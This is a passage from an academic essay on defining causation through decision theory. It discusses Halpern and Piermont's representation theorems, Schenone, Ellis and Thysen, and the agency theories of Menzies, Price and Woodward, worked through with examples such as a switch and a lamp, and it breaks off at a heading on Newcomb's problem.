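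The agent ranks all such actions. The theorem seeks a causal model, a probability p(k) for each context k, and a utility u for each complete list of values, such that the agent prefers A to B exactly when A has the higher expected utility:

Σₖ p(k) u(A(k)).

Here A(k) is the complete list of values that results from action A in context k. To find it, one proceeds as follows:

1. Solve the equations in context k to find the values that the variables have before anyone acts.
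2. Use these values to check the "if" conditions, and so find which variables A sets.
3. Set those variables to the chosen values, and solve again.

### A switch and a lamp

Suppose Ana is deciding whether to turn on a switch. The endogenous variables are the switch and the lamp. The only exogenous variable is the power, which works with probability 0.9. At the moment the switch is off and the lamp is dark. Ana values light at 10, and subtracts 1 if the switch is on, because it hums. She thinks that the switch controls the lamp whenever the power works. Ben has the same tastes but thinks that the switch does nothing except hum. If the power works, they assign these utilities:

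| Action | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Turn the switch on | 9 | −1 |
| Turn the switch on and make the lamp lit | 9 | 9 |
| Turn the switch on and make the lamp dark | −1 | −1 |
| Make the lamp lit | 10 | 10 |

"Make the lamp lit" means lighting it without using the switch, for example with a battery.

Halpern and Piermont's central test compares setting Y with setting both Y and Z. Ana is indifferent between turning the switch on and turning it on while also making the lamp lit. She gains nothing from the battery because she expects the switch to light the lamp anyway. Ben would pay for the battery. He is indifferent between turning the switch on and turning it on while making the lamp dark, because he expects it to stay dark. In general, do[Y ← y] leads to Z = z, in the agent's opinion, if she is indifferent between

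do[Y ← y] and do[Y ← y, Z ← z].

She makes this comparison supposing that every variable starts with a specified value. In the example, both actions begin with "if the power works, the switch is off and the lamp is dark, then ...".

One such indifference does not show a belief about causes. Ben expects the lamp to be dark after he turns the switch on, but he does not think that the switch makes it dark. Y matters to Z only if setting Y changes which values of Z pass the test, in which case Halpern and Piermont say that Z is affected by Y. For Ana, "dark" passes if she does nothing and "lit" passes if she turns the switch on, so the lamp is affected by the switch. The switch is not affected by the lamp, because she expects the switch to stay off if she lights the lamp with a battery.

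If the power is off, turning the switch on gives Ana only the hum, so the expected utility of turning it on is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8.0. The conditional action "if the power works, turn the switch on" has an expected utility of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

### The axioms

Halpern and Piermont take their first axiom, cancellation, from earlier work by Blume, Easley and Halpern. It applies to two lists of actions, A₁, …, Aₙ and B₁, …, Bₙ, that prescribe the same simple actions the same number of times for every setting of the initial values. If the agent likes each A at least as much as the corresponding B in every pair but the last, she must like Bₙ at least as much as Aₙ.

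The axiom implies, for example, that preferences are transitive. It also implies that what an agent prefers to do in one situation does not depend on her plans for another. Suppose Ana prefers "if it is dark, turn the switch on, otherwise open the window" to "if it is dark, light a candle, otherwise open the window". Her preference must stay the same if both actions end with "otherwise go out" instead.

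Cancellation is enough for a representation with states and utilities, but not for one with causes. Four more axioms supply the causal structure:

- Model uniqueness: in each context, the agent gives weight to at most one list of initial values. For any other list, she does not care what she would do if it were true.
- Definiteness: after any intervention, every variable that the agent did not set has at least one value that passes the test.
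- Centeredness: setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing else.
- Recursivity: the relation "is affected by" contains no cycles.

Because of model uniqueness, the agent is certain of the equations, but it can still represent uncertainty about what causes what. If Ana were unsure whether the switch controlled the lamp, she could add the wiring as an exogenous variable and let the lamp's equation depend on it. Heckerman and Shachter's mapping variables similarly put all uncertainty into things that the decisions cannot change.

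Halpern and Piermont's first theorem states that an agent's preferences obey the five axioms if and only if some causal model, probabilities and utilities represent them in the way described. The proof uses an older account, by the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, of sentences such as "if she turned the switch on, the lamp would be lit". They call this sentence true if, among the possible worlds where she turns the switch on, the lamp is lit in the one closest to the actual world. Halpern and Piermont use the agent's preferences to rank worlds by closeness, then convert the ranking into equations.

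More than one causal model may fit the same preferences. To obtain a single model, Halpern and Piermont strengthen definiteness so that exactly one value must pass the test after each intervention. The model is then unique for every context the agent gives weight to. Ana's preferences meet the stronger condition because she cares about both the lamp and the hum.

### When the agent does not care

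Suppose Ana is about to leave the house and no longer cares about the lamp but still dislikes the hum. Turning the switch on is worth −1 to her whether she also lights the lamp, darkens it or leaves it alone. Both values of the lamp pass the test, so she satisfies the ordinary axiom of definiteness but not the stronger one.

The first theorem still provides a representation, but not a unique one. In one model the switch controls the lamp, and in another the lamp stays dark whatever Ana does. Both give every action the same expected utility. Halpern and Piermont accept this lack of uniqueness, since preferences cannot distinguish between outcomes that the agent values equally. To construct a particular model, they break ties in favor of the value that the variable already has, which for Ana gives the model in which the lamp stays dark. That model would contain no effect of the switch on the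 lamp even if she had wired the switch herself.

The condition for uniqueness is therefore very demanding. The agent must care about every endogenous variable, even with all the others held fixed. People care about many things only as means to something else, which causes a further problem. Suppose Ana values light only because she wants to read. Reading adds 10 to her utility, the hum still subtracts 1, and she can read only if the lamp is lit. She thinks the switch controls the lamp and the lamp determines whether she reads.

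If she does nothing else, she cares whether she lights the lamp, because she could then read, so only "dark" passes the test. If she makes sure that she can read by using a flashlight, she no longer cares about the lamp, so both "dark" and "lit" pass. By Halpern and Piermont's definition, reading then affects the lamp. The lamp also affects reading, which creates a cycle and violates recursivity.

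Yet Ana maximizes expected utility with a causal model that has no cycles. Some agents who have such a representation therefore violate the axioms, so the theorem is too strong as stated. The example does not affect the other direction, from the axioms to a causal model.

### Bets on the effects of a policy

Offering a person a bet on the lamp gives her a reason to care whether it is lit. In Schenone's *Causality* (2017), the agent chooses a policy, which sets some variables and leaves the rest to nature, and then chooses among monetary bets on the rest. If Ana prefers a bet on "lit" to one on "dark" after turning the switch on, she reveals what she expects, even if she has no use for the light.

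Schenone's example concerns ability, education and lifetime earnings. In it, a bet pays $1 if Mr. Kane earns more than $100,000 a year and loses $1 otherwise. An agent may accept the bet after observing that he earned a degree, which suggests ability, but refuse it after forcing him to get one.

Under Schenone's definition, an agent treats one variable as a cause of another if, with every other variable set to a constant value, setting the first changes how she would bet on the second. For instance, she treats education as a cause of earnings if, with ability held constant, she would bet differently on Kane's earnings after giving him a college degree than after giving him a PhD. This definition covers only direct causes. If ability affects earnings only through education, it does not count as a cause of earnings, because education is among the variables held constant. Heckerman and Shachter's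 definition would count ability as a cause if a decision could change earnings by changing ability. Halpern and Piermont classify Schenone's approach as statistical, but his definition depends on interventions as much as theirs does.

His axioms connect these causes to the agent's probabilities:

1. Causes do not form cycles.
2. The causes of a variable remain informative about it. After learning or setting some of them, the agent would still pay something to learn the rest.
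3. If neither of two variables causes the other, they are independent given the causes of both.

He also assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, gives every combination of values some probability, and includes every variable that could confound the relationships. He proves that the axioms hold if and only if a directed acyclic graph represents all the agent's beliefs, both with and without interventions. There is only one such graph, and its arrows run from cause to effect as he defines them. From this he concludes that no other definition of cause satisfies the axioms. The uniqueness is relative to the agent's beliefs about interventions, which his framework takes as input.

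These three axioms do not let the agent calculate the effects of interventions from observations. For that, Schenone adds a fourth. Once she knows the values of all the causes of a variable, it must not matter to her whether those values arose naturally or someone set them. Dawid makes a similar assumption when he requires recovery to be independent of the regime given severity and treatment. With the fourth axiom, the agent's beliefs after each intervention match the ones that Pearl's method gives. If she thinks that education affects ability and that ability alone affects earnings, for example, then

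P(earnings | set education) = Σ P(earnings | ability) P(ability | education),

where the sum runs over levels of ability. Every term on the right can come from ordinary records. A person could accept Schenone's first three axioms, and so have a causal graph, while rejecting the fourth. She might think that a forced degree teaches people less than a chosen one.

### Causal beliefs revealed by data

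Few people choose between "turn the switch on" and "turn the switch on and separately make the lamp lit". Ellis and Thysen (2022), in *Subjective Causality in Choice*, infer causal beliefs from more ordinary choices. Their agent uses her own causal graph to interpret a set of data, then chooses the action she expects to work best. An analyst infers her causal beliefs from how her choices change with the data.

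In their example, a doctor chooses between treatments for Alzheimer's disease. Her data include two features of the brain that accompany the disease, plaques and tangles:

| | Healthy | Diseased | Share healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plaques, no tangles | 18 | 12 | 0.6 |
| Plaques, no tangles | 7 | 3 | 0.7 |
| No plaques, tangles | 2 | 8 | 0.2 |
| Plaques, tangles | 9 | 21 | 0.3 |

Almost no one who received treatment *a* has plaques, and almost everyone who received treatment *b* does. A quarter of the patients without plaques have tangles, compared with three quarters of those with plaques.

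Suppose the doctor thinks that the treatments affect tangles. She then predicts that the share of healthy patients will be about ¾ × 0.6 + ¼ × 0.2 = 0.5 with treatment *a* and ¼ × 0.7 + ¾ × 0.3 = 0.4 with treatment *b*, so she chooses *a*. Suppose instead she thinks that patients' tangles influenced which treatment they received. She then uses the share of all patients who have tangles, which is one half, and predicts ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.4 for *a* and ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.5 for *b*, so she chooses *b*. As with the hospital records, the same numbers support opposite policies under different causal assumptions, so the doctor's choice shows which of the two causal beliefs she holds.

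The analyst can learn more by changing the data. If plaques are unrelated to everything else in the data, and the doctor then considers all treatments equally good whatever the other correlations, she must think every effect of treatment on health runs through plaques. Ellis and Thysen prove that the analyst can identify every feature of her graph that affects her choices from a finite number of well-chosen data sets. These features are the outcome she cares about, the confounders she adjusts for, and the causal chains from her action or a confounder to the outcome that she could not shorten by leaving out a variable.

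Her choices do not reveal the rest of her graph. Suppose she thinks that treatment affects only plaques, that plaques affect health, and that part of this effect runs through tangles. She would make the same choices if she had never heard of tangles, because she needs only the total effect of plaques on health. Her choices can still reveal her beliefs about plaques even if she does not care about plaques for their own sake, as long as she thinks they affect something she does care about.

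The method depends on strong assumptions about how the agent reasons, including that she never revises her causal graph, however badly it fits the data, and that her graph has an arrow between any two direct causes of the same variable. Ellis and Thysen also study agents whose own choices generate the data. Such an agent can mistake a correlation she created for a causal effect, and so come to prefer an action because she takes it often.

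### Doubt about the graph, and shorter descriptions

People are often unsure which causal graph is right. Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making*, propose a "Causal Savage Theorem" for this case. The agent assigns a probability P(g) to each possible causal model g and chooses the action *a* that maximizes

Σ_c u(c) Σ_g P_g(c | do(a)) P(g),

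where c runs over the consequences. She makes a prediction with each model as if it were true, and weights the predictions by her confidence in the models.

Suppose she assigns probability 0.8 to the hypothesis that the switch controls the lamp. In that case, the lamp lights with probability 0.9 if she turns the switch on and stays dark if she leaves it off. She assigns the remaining 0.2 to the hypothesis that the lamp responds only to movement, in which case it is lit with probability 0.4 whatever she does with the switch. Her overall probability of light is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80 if she turns the switch on and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 if she does not.

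Someone who is certain of a single model with the probabilities 0.80 and 0.08 would make the same choices. The theorem guarantees that suitable probabilities over models exist, but an observer cannot recover them from the decision maker's ranking of these actions. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues also include an axiom that choosing an action means intervening on the true causal model of the environment. They thus assume that actions have a causal structure, and their theorem is more useful as a rule for acting under causal uncertainty than as a way to learn what someone believes.

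According to Halpern and Piermont, Alexander and Gilboa understand causality through a reduction in Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given set of data. For example, a log of the switch and the lamp over a thousand evenings takes much less space if it records only the switch and adds the rule that the lamp is lit when the switch is on. In this simple case, recording only the lamp and deriving the switch would save just as much space, so a shorter description alone would not show which controls which. Ellis and Thysen point out that Alexander and Gilboa do not explicitly connect their notion of causality to choice, so it gives no direct way to infer a person's causal beliefs from what she does.

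### From causal beliefs to values

The representation theorems allow an agent to value outcomes in almost any way. In *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (July 2026), Vassend proposed that an agent's causal beliefs should also constrain her utilities. Someone who values a headache pill only when she has a headache does so because she thinks it relieves headaches. If she learned that it had no effect, having a headache should no longer change how much she values taking it.

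To state the idea precisely, Vassend defines the value of x given y as the value that x adds once y is in place:

u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y).

Vassend's condition reverses the rule that a variable is probabilistically independent of its non-descendants given its parents. The value of a variable given its direct effects must not depend on any other variables except its causes. The condition applies only if the graph includes every shared effect of any two of its variables.

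For example, an antibiotic may relieve symptoms and may cause an adverse reaction, and some patients have a risk factor for the reaction. The risk factor can affect how much a doctor values giving the drug, but it should make no further difference once she takes as given whether the symptoms improve and whether the reaction occurs. If she learns that the supposed risk factor does not cause the reaction, she should ignore it.

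Vassend derives the condition from three assumptions, including a principle from causal decision theory that the value of an intervention depends only on its effects. He does not claim that the condition always holds, and exceptions are easy to imagine. A sculptor may want two statues on different islands to match, even if no one will ever see both. The value of each statue then depends on the other, although they have no shared effect, and her preference is not obviously mistaken.

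When Vassend's condition holds, one can check an agent's utilities against her causal model. Suppose Ana dislikes the hum only when the power is off, even if she takes as given whether the lamp is lit. Halpern and Piermont's theorem allows this. Under Vassend's condition, either her graph is missing a shared effect of the switch and the power, such as a surge when the power returns, or her utilities do not fit her causal beliefs. The condition also makes utilities easier to update. If an agent discovers a new effect, she only has to reconsider the values of that effect and its direct causes.

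However, utilities alone do not reveal a causal graph. An agent who values each variable separately and adds up the values satisfies the condition for every possible graph. Vassend has to take the graph as given, whereas the representation theorems are meant to recover it.

### Whether the theorems define cause

Halpern and Piermont show how much of a person's causal model we can recover from her preferences. Preferences between the actions they consider can distinguish even the two doctors who agreed about the results of every act but disagreed about how many patients the drug would hurt. If the patient's type is an exogenous variable, one possible action is "withhold the drug if it would hurt the patient, and otherwise give it". Only the first doctor prefers this to giving the drug to everyone, but neither doctor can carry it out without a test for the patient's type.

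Other comparisons are even harder because they involve impossible actions. For the cylinder of gas, an agent would have to rank actions that set pressure and volume independently. Savage also asks people to rank imaginary acts, so this problem is not unique to the causal theorems. But it means an observer could never see most of the choices those theorems rely on.

The agent must also understand each action as an intervention. Suppose Ana is sure that the switch lights the lamp, but thinks that the battery would leak onto her carpet. She would then rather just turn the switch on than turn it on and also make the lamp lit. The test gives the wrong answer because making the lamp lit would also affect the carpet, so it is no longer an atomic intervention. As with the gift of stolen money, she needs causal knowledge to recognize this.

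The theorems therefore do not define cause in noncausal terms. Heckerman and Shachter at least try to do so. Halpern and Piermont start with interventions, and Schenone also uses them to define cause explicitly. Ellis and Thysen do not need rankings of artificial interventions, but they assume that the agent already uses a causal graph and Pearl's formula to predict the results of her actions.

The theorems can define a causal belief. Some philosophers hold that to believe something to a certain degree just is to be willing to bet on it at certain odds. One could similarly hold that to believe that a switch controls a lamp is to have preferences like Ana's. But this would not define the causal relation that the belief is about. Ana and Ben both obey the axioms, and Halpern and Piermont's method recovers a causal model from each person's preferences. To find out which of them is right about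 the lamp, someone has to turn the switch on while the power is working.

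## Whether the definition is circular or too dependent on agents

Defining cause in terms of choices may be circular. Someone who turns on a switch to see whether a lamp lights is trying to make something happen, and to make something happen is to cause it. Philosophers were debating this objection long before Heckerman and Shachter wrote, because several had already defined causes as means an agent could use to reach an end. Critics also objected that such definitions leave out causes nobody can manipulate, such as the movements that produce earthquakes, and that they make causation depend on the existence of agents.

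### Causes as means to an end

In 1955 the philosopher Douglas Gasking proposed that people say A causes B when they could produce an event of B's kind by producing one of A's kind. *The Causation Recipe* (2010) defends this view against the charge that it explains nothing. G. H. von Wright developed a similar theory in 1971. He held that thinking of two events as cause and effect means thinking of them in terms of possible action, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *An Early Version of an Agency Theory*.

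Peter Menzies and Huw Price gave the theory its best-known form in "Causation as a Secondary Quality" (1993). They defined A as a cause of a distinct event B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. They credited the basic idea to Gasking, von Wright and R. G. Collingwood, who wrote *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940).

They define when a means is effective using what they call agent probabilities. The agent probability of B given A is the probability that B would have if someone freely chose to bring A about, so that A's history began with her choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, A causes B on this view if the agent probability of B given A is higher than the unconditional probability of B. In the hospital example, the unconditional probability of recovery is 0.60, since 600 of the 1,000 patients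 recovered. The forecast for giving everyone the drug is 0.70, so the drug causes recovery.

This test is stricter than Heckerman and Shachter's. Under this test, a bet on a fair coin does not cause winning, because it leaves the probability at 1/2, and a drug that only ever did harm would not cause recovery. Heckerman and Shachter count both as causes.

Menzies and Price argue that causation is related to people as agents in the way that color is related to people as observers. On one common theory, an object is red if it would look red to a normal observer under standard conditions. Philosophers call such properties secondary qualities because their definition refers to a human response.

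They use the comparison to answer several objections. One is that agency theorists confuse how people find out about causes with what causes are. They reply that someone who defines red by how things look does not make this mistake, because on her theory being red consists in looking a certain way to observers.

### Whether "bringing about" is already causal

The charge of circularity is more serious, because to bring about A seems to be nothing other than to cause A.

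Von Wright answered that an action is logically connected to its result. If the window is still shut, nobody has opened it, so the opening is part of the action and not an effect of it. He accepted that this makes action as basic a concept as causation. His point about the word "open" seems right, but it does not remove the causal question. The window opened because someone pushed it, and the push could have failed to move it.

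Menzies and Price based their argument on how people learn causal concepts. A child can learn what "looks red" means from samples of red things, without first having a concept of color. Similarly, they argued that everyone has direct experience, from an early age, of doing one thing and thereby achieving another. People can learn what "bringing about" means from these cases before they have a general concept of cause.

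The philosopher James Woodward objected that people do not derive the concept of cause from conscious experience, since much causal learning consists of acquiring skills and habits. Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, replies that he and Menzies meant "experience" in the sense of having done something. An employer who asks for teaching experience, for example, wants people who have taught rather than only watched lessons.

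Even if this answers Woodward, it explains only how someone could acquire the concept of cause. Price grants that it would not satisfy a person who asks what a world must contain for there to be causation in it. If told that causation is built out of agency, that person can object that agency is itself a case of causation, so the account assumes what it is meant to explain.

Price therefore recommends a different project, which he calls philosophical anthropology. It aims to explain why creatures like us came to think and talk in terms of causes. Whoever gives the explanation may use causal language to describe what those creatures do. The creatures must be agents, but they do not need to think of themselves as agents before they talk about causes. This project avoids the circle because it does not try to define causation in other terms.

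### The function from acts and states to consequences

Heckerman and Shachter had the more ambitious aim of building causal reasoning on primitives, which are concepts one uses without defining them. They wrote in 1995 that primitives should, as far as possible, have simple and universal meanings, so that people can test causal claims and trust causal inferences. They started from acts, states, consequences and the function that gives the consequence of each act in each state, because they thought that neither cause nor Pearl's atomic interventions met this standard.

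The best argument that the definition is circular is that that function specifies what would happen under every act, including acts nobody performs. For example, one of the smoker's states is "she gets cancer only if she continues". If she believes this state is possible, she already believes that continuing to smoke might give her cancer, so the definition only restates her belief.

Describing states without mentioning acts, as Savage does when he calls the egg good or rotten, is not enough to avoid this. The smoker could list just two states, "I will get cancer" and "I will not". Each state, together with either act, fixes whether she gets cancer, so her list meets the formal requirement. But in each state the outcome is the same whether she continues or quits, so cancer is unresponsive to her decision and, by the definition, smoking does not cause it.

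Her list is a mistake if smoking affects which of the two states is true, but that is a causal reason for rejecting it. A purely statistical rule, such as "the states must be unrelated to smoking in the population", would wrongly reject the list in other cases. If a gene caused both smoking and cancer, and quitting made no difference, the two states would be related to smoking but the list would be correct.

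Heckerman and Shachter avoid the bad list of states by constructing states from acts and consequences, which gives the smoker four states instead of two. She must then use her causal beliefs to decide which of the four are possible. Smoking is a cause for her only if she keeps at least one of the two states in which her choice changes the consequence.

They acknowledge part of this, writing that a claim about which state is the true one is often a counterfactual, which no observation can verify. That is a weakness by the standard they set for other people's primitives. For example, no randomized trial could have settled the two doctors' disagreement about how many patients a drug would hurt.

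The best counterargument is that their starting point is much narrower than what they derive from it. The function covers only the consequences of the decision maker's own acts. They use it to define when one chance variable causes another, which interventions are atomic, and what the disturbances in Pearl's equations represent. In the stolen-money example, one only has to say how wealthy and how happy the person would be with the gift and without it. One does not first have to classify the gift as an intervention on wealth.

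Decision theorists need the function anyway. A cook who has never thought about what causation is still has to know what happens if she breaks a rotten egg into the bowl. Anyone who accepts Savage's way of describing decisions can therefore adopt Heckerman and Shachter's definition without adding a new primitive.

Both arguments seem sound, and they are compatible. Heckerman and Shachter reduce a family of causal notions to one, "what would happen if I did this", which they leave undefined and which is itself causal. This simplifies the subject, but it does not explain causation to someone who has no causal concepts. None of their theorems requires the function to be free of causal content, so they could concede the point and lose little. Dawid concedes it openly. He sides with the agency theorists and treats external manipulation as an undefined primitive that people understand well enough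 intuitively, although philosophers dispute it.

### Interventions without agents

Woodward thinks free action is the wrong notion for Menzies and Price to use. The doctors in the hospital could have freely chosen every prescription after seeing how ill their patients were, and the records would still make a helpful drug look harmful. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward describes an experimenter who looks up the air pressure and freely sets a barometer dial to match. The dial will still predict storms without causing them.

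Agency theorists could add that the choice must be unrelated to any other cause of the outcome. But even if a drug's chemistry does nothing for a patient, the act of giving it to her can cause recovery through a placebo effect.

Woodward's solution, which he set out in *Making Things Happen* (2003), is to define an intervention by its causal features. A variable I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

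- I alone determines the value of X, so the usual causes of X no longer influence it.
- I does not cause Y by any route that bypasses X.
- Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- I leaves every other cause of Y unchanged, apart from those on the path from I through X to Y.

Roughly, X is a cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. The doctor who prescribes according to severity violates the third condition, and the placebo effect violates the second. A trial that assigns the drug by lottery and conceals who receives it could meet all four.

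Heckerman and Shachter need fewer conditions than Woodward. Their requirement that a direct intervention change other variables only through X resembles his second condition. They do not need the first, because a recommendation that some patients ignore can still show that "taken" is a cause of "cured". Nor do they need the third, because they compare two acts in the same state, so severity is the same under both. But nobody can observe two acts in the same state, whereas an experimenter can try to arrange an intervention that meets Woodward's conditions.

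Woodward's conditions for an intervention do not mention people, so a natural process can meet them without human involvement. Scientists call such a process a natural experiment. But every condition contains a causal term, so Woodward's definition of causation in terms of intervention is circular. He accepts this, and even says that critics who called manipulability theories circular had understated their case, since an intervention must meet several other causal conditions besides causing a change in X.

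Woodward considers the circle harmless because an experimenter can check the four conditions without knowing whether X causes Y. She needs to know how her lottery works and what else affects recovery. By combining this knowledge with the correlation she observes, she learns something new about the drug. He thinks Pearl's definition of an intervention on X is more open to the charge of circularity because it requires every other mechanism to stay intact, including any that connects X to Y.

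An account that is circular in this way can still differ from other accounts about which things are causes. On Woodward's account, a gardener's failure to water a plant is a cause of its death if watering would have saved it. Some philosophers hold that a cause must transmit something like energy or momentum to its effect, which rules out the gardener's failure as a cause.

Woodward also uses interventions to distinguish kinds of cause. Suppose a drug directly raises a patient's health score by 6 points but also adds 2 units of a hormone, each unit of which lowers the score by 3. The effects cancel, so giving the drug doesn't change the score, and the drug is not what Woodward calls a total cause of health. If a second intervention holds the hormone fixed, giving the drug adds 6 points, so the drug is a direct cause. The decision-based definition gives matching results. Health is unresponsive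 to the drug when the drug is the only decision, but when the doctor can also control the hormone, the drug and the hormone together are a set of causes of health.

If every test of a causal claim relies on other causal claims, it is unclear where anyone's first causal knowledge comes from. Woodward suggests that people tend by default to treat their own voluntary actions as interventions and the changes that soon follow as effects. Someone who flips a wall switch in an unfamiliar house and sees a light go on and off usually concludes, correctly, that the switch controls the light. A baby whose leg is tied by a string to a mobile usually learns in the same way that kicking moves the mobile, and neither the adult nor the baby needs a concept of intervention to do this.

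Price welcomes this suggestion because it gives agency a central place in how people come to think about causes. He compares it to the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's example of a man in a tie shop who learns to allow for unusual lighting when he judges a tie's color. People likewise start with causal judgments based on their own actions and learn to correct them for things like placebo effects. Price and Woodward still disagree about whether intervention or agency comes first in the explanation.

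### Earthquakes and tides

Agency theorists also have to explain causes that nobody can manipulate. Von Wright's example is the eruption of Vesuvius that destroyed Pompeii. He divided the disaster into smaller events of kinds that people can produce, such as a stone striking a man's head or a roof collapsing under a load. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward objects that this does not explain what it means to say that two galaxies attract each other. The galaxies resemble falling objects on Earth in that the same law of gravity governs both, but this similarity has nothing to do with anyone's experience of acting.

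Menzies and Price discuss the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, which was caused by friction between continental plates. They argue that when an agent can use one event to bring about another, this is because of certain intrinsic, noncausal features of the situation. If a situation beyond anyone's control has the same features, people can infer that it contains the same causal relation. In the earthquake's case, the comparison is with artificial models of moving plates, which seismologists can manipulate.

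Woodward replies that a small model can look very much like a real fault and still omit processes that matter at full scale. To know that the model resembles the fault in the relevant way, a seismologist must know that the same causal processes operate in both. If so, Menzies and Price have used causation to explain how their definition extends to earthquakes.

Price answers that Woodward has the same problem. Everyone believes that there are causes inside the sun, where no one will ever intervene, so everyone needs a principle for extending causal claims from familiar cases to remote ones. That principle might rest on noncausal similarities or on symmetries in the laws of physics, and Price says that an agency theorist can use whatever Woodward uses. This is a fair defense of the agency view that Price now holds, but not of the 1993 attempt at a reduction, since Woodward never claimed that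 his principle was free of causal notions.

Another option is to say that friction causes earthquakes because someone who could move the plates could thereby produce an earthquake. Menzies and Price considered this and rejected it, because a thing's disposition to behave in a certain way can disappear or be masked when someone tests it. Woodward adds that the suggestion is unhelpful for the very early universe, which was too hot for even atoms to exist. It is hard to say what we should imagine when we imagine someone acting there. Heckerman and Shachter's imaginary decisions face the same difficulty.

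In *Causation in Contemporary Perspective*, Popa argues that von Wright also explained such causes through counterfactuals and modeled causal relations on controlled experiments. She therefore places him closer to Woodward than to the agency theorists.

Woodward's own account has difficulty with the claim that the moon's gravity causes the tides, because there may be no way to move the moon without also disturbing the tides directly. A massive object that pulled the moon out of its orbit would pull on the oceans too, which would violate the second condition. Woodward replies that an intervention does not have to be physically possible. We only need a well-supported theory from which we can work out what would happen if it occurred, and Newton's theory lets us do this for the tides.

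This seems to give the right answer about the moon, but the answer now comes mostly from Newton's theory. A person can calculate the tides for a moon in a different place without asking how it got there. She uses the notion of an intervention to decide what to hold fixed, namely everything else that acts on the oceans.

Even this broad sense of "possible" may not cover the claim that the state of the whole universe at one time causes its state at a later time. Pearl has written that causality disappears from a model of the whole universe because nothing is left outside it to manipulate it. Other philosophers disagree, arguing that one can still suppose a different state and apply the laws to it. The same problem arises for a decision maker, because her choice is part of the state in such a model.

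### Causes in a world without agents

If causes are means that agents could use, it may seem that there would be no causes without agents. Menzies and Price answer by comparing causation to color. Sunsets were red before any creature could see them, because we apply our present standards when we describe the distant past. In the same way, friction between tectonic plates would cause earthquakes even if no one had ever existed. In 1993 they also thought that agents with different powers would recognize the same causal relations. The only exceptions would be beings who could think but not act, like the intelligent trees that the philosopher Michael Dummett imagined.

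Price later changed his mind about this. He imagines agents in a part of the universe where the thermodynamic arrow, the direction in time in which disorder increases, is reversed. Our future would be their past, so they would disagree with us about which events are causes and which are effects. Price holds that neither side would be wrong.

Price compares causes to foreigners. People on both sides of a border use the word "foreigner" in the same sense, but each side applies it to the other. Foreigners are real, and there are facts to discover about where they live. But who counts as a foreigner depends on who is speaking, and people who belonged to no nation or tribe would have no use for the word. He thinks the concept of cause depends in both of these ways on our being agents with a particular direction in time.

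Price traces this dependence to how deliberation works. A person making a decision divides the world into matters she can decide, directly or indirectly, and everything else, which she treats as fixed. Anything she could find out before choosing must count as fixed, because she cannot already know something she is still free to decide. Heckerman and Shachter have the same rule, and took it to agree with the fact that effects cannot precede their causes. For Price, "before" refers to the agent's own order of time, so agents whose order of time was reversed would see causes running the other way.

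The division can also vary between ordinary people. In Woodward's example, a patient dies because he had no antibiotics, and no one blames a stranger in a distant city who could have brought him some. Woodward grants that causal claims depend to a limited extent on which possibilities people take seriously. Price says people usually treat the stranger's behavior as fixed, which in Heckerman and Shachter's terms means leaving it off the list of decisions.

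Woodward rejects the idea that our interests or abilities create causal relations, an idea he says would credit us with godlike powers. He argues that the point of distinguishing causes from mere correlations is to pick out relations that would hold whether or not anyone used them. He also asks why evolution would have led people and animals to draw this distinction if nothing in the world corresponded to it.

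Price replies that "here" and "now" also depend on the speaker, and that creatures who have to find their way around could not do without them. He agrees that people who share a perspective can be right or wrong about what causes what, but he claims that a view from outside every perspective would not settle the direction of causation. He imagines a distant region that we can reach only through two wormholes. If we sent one of two matching clocks through each, they would come out running in opposite directions in time. Which events we could use to manipulate which others would then depend on the wormhole we took. Someone who insists that causation in that region has one true direction would have to admit that we might have no way of knowing it.

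These examples make a stronger case that the direction of causation depends on the agent than that its existence does. Price himself says that the reversed agents might pick out the same relation as we do but see it running the opposite way. Neither the reversed agents nor the stranger with the antibiotics gives us reason to think that whether aspirin relieves headaches depends on the agent. A critic could add that disorder increases in opposite directions in the two regions, so the disagreement may reflect a physical difference between the regions as well as a difference between the agents.

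Price accepts Woodward's distinction between three kinds of agent. The first knows only that certain results follow its own actions. The second understands that the same results follow when other agents act. The third also understands that the same relations hold in nature when no one acts. Price calls the distinction an advance on his work with Menzies, and compares it to the difference between having a private sensation of red and seeing that a tomato is red.

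Heckerman and Shachter's definition by itself requires only the first kind of understanding. A doctor who believes that "taken" is a cause of "cured" with respect to her recommendation has a belief about the results of her own advice, which doesn't imply that a patient who buys the drug without consulting her will do equally well. To learn from such patients or predict their outcomes, she needs a further assumption, like the ones Dawid uses to connect the idle regime to the imposed ones.

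## When a choice is itself evidence about the world

A doctor who predicts only the results of her own advice still assumes that her choice carries no information about the state of the world. Recommending the drug may change what the patient does, but it must not indicate what type of patient he is. Otherwise she could not use the same probabilities of patient types for both recommendations.

Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about what to do when this assumption fails. The argument bears on decision-based accounts because they need to distinguish what a choice changes from what it only reveals.

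### Where the assumption enters

Savage gives each state a single probability, whichever act the person is considering. The expected utility of an act *a* is

Σₛ P(s) u(a(s)),

where a(s) is the consequence of *a* in state *s*. Halpern and Piermont treat contexts in the same way. Menzies and Price build the assumption into their agent probabilities, which suppose that an act's history begins with a free choice. In Dawid's version of the hospital example, it appears as the condition that the share of severe cases is the same in every regime.

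Heckerman and Shachter define each state as a list of what would happen under every act, so the states are unresponsive to the decisions by construction. They infer that the states are also probabilistically independent of the decisions. Like Dawid, they assign no probabilities to the decisions, but that alone does not make a state independent of a decision, because an influence diagram can contain different values of P(x | D) for different acts without containing P(D).

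Their definition of cause compares two acts within one state, so a person can apply it without this assumption or any probabilities. She needs the assumption when she uses her causal beliefs to choose an act.

### Newcomb's problem

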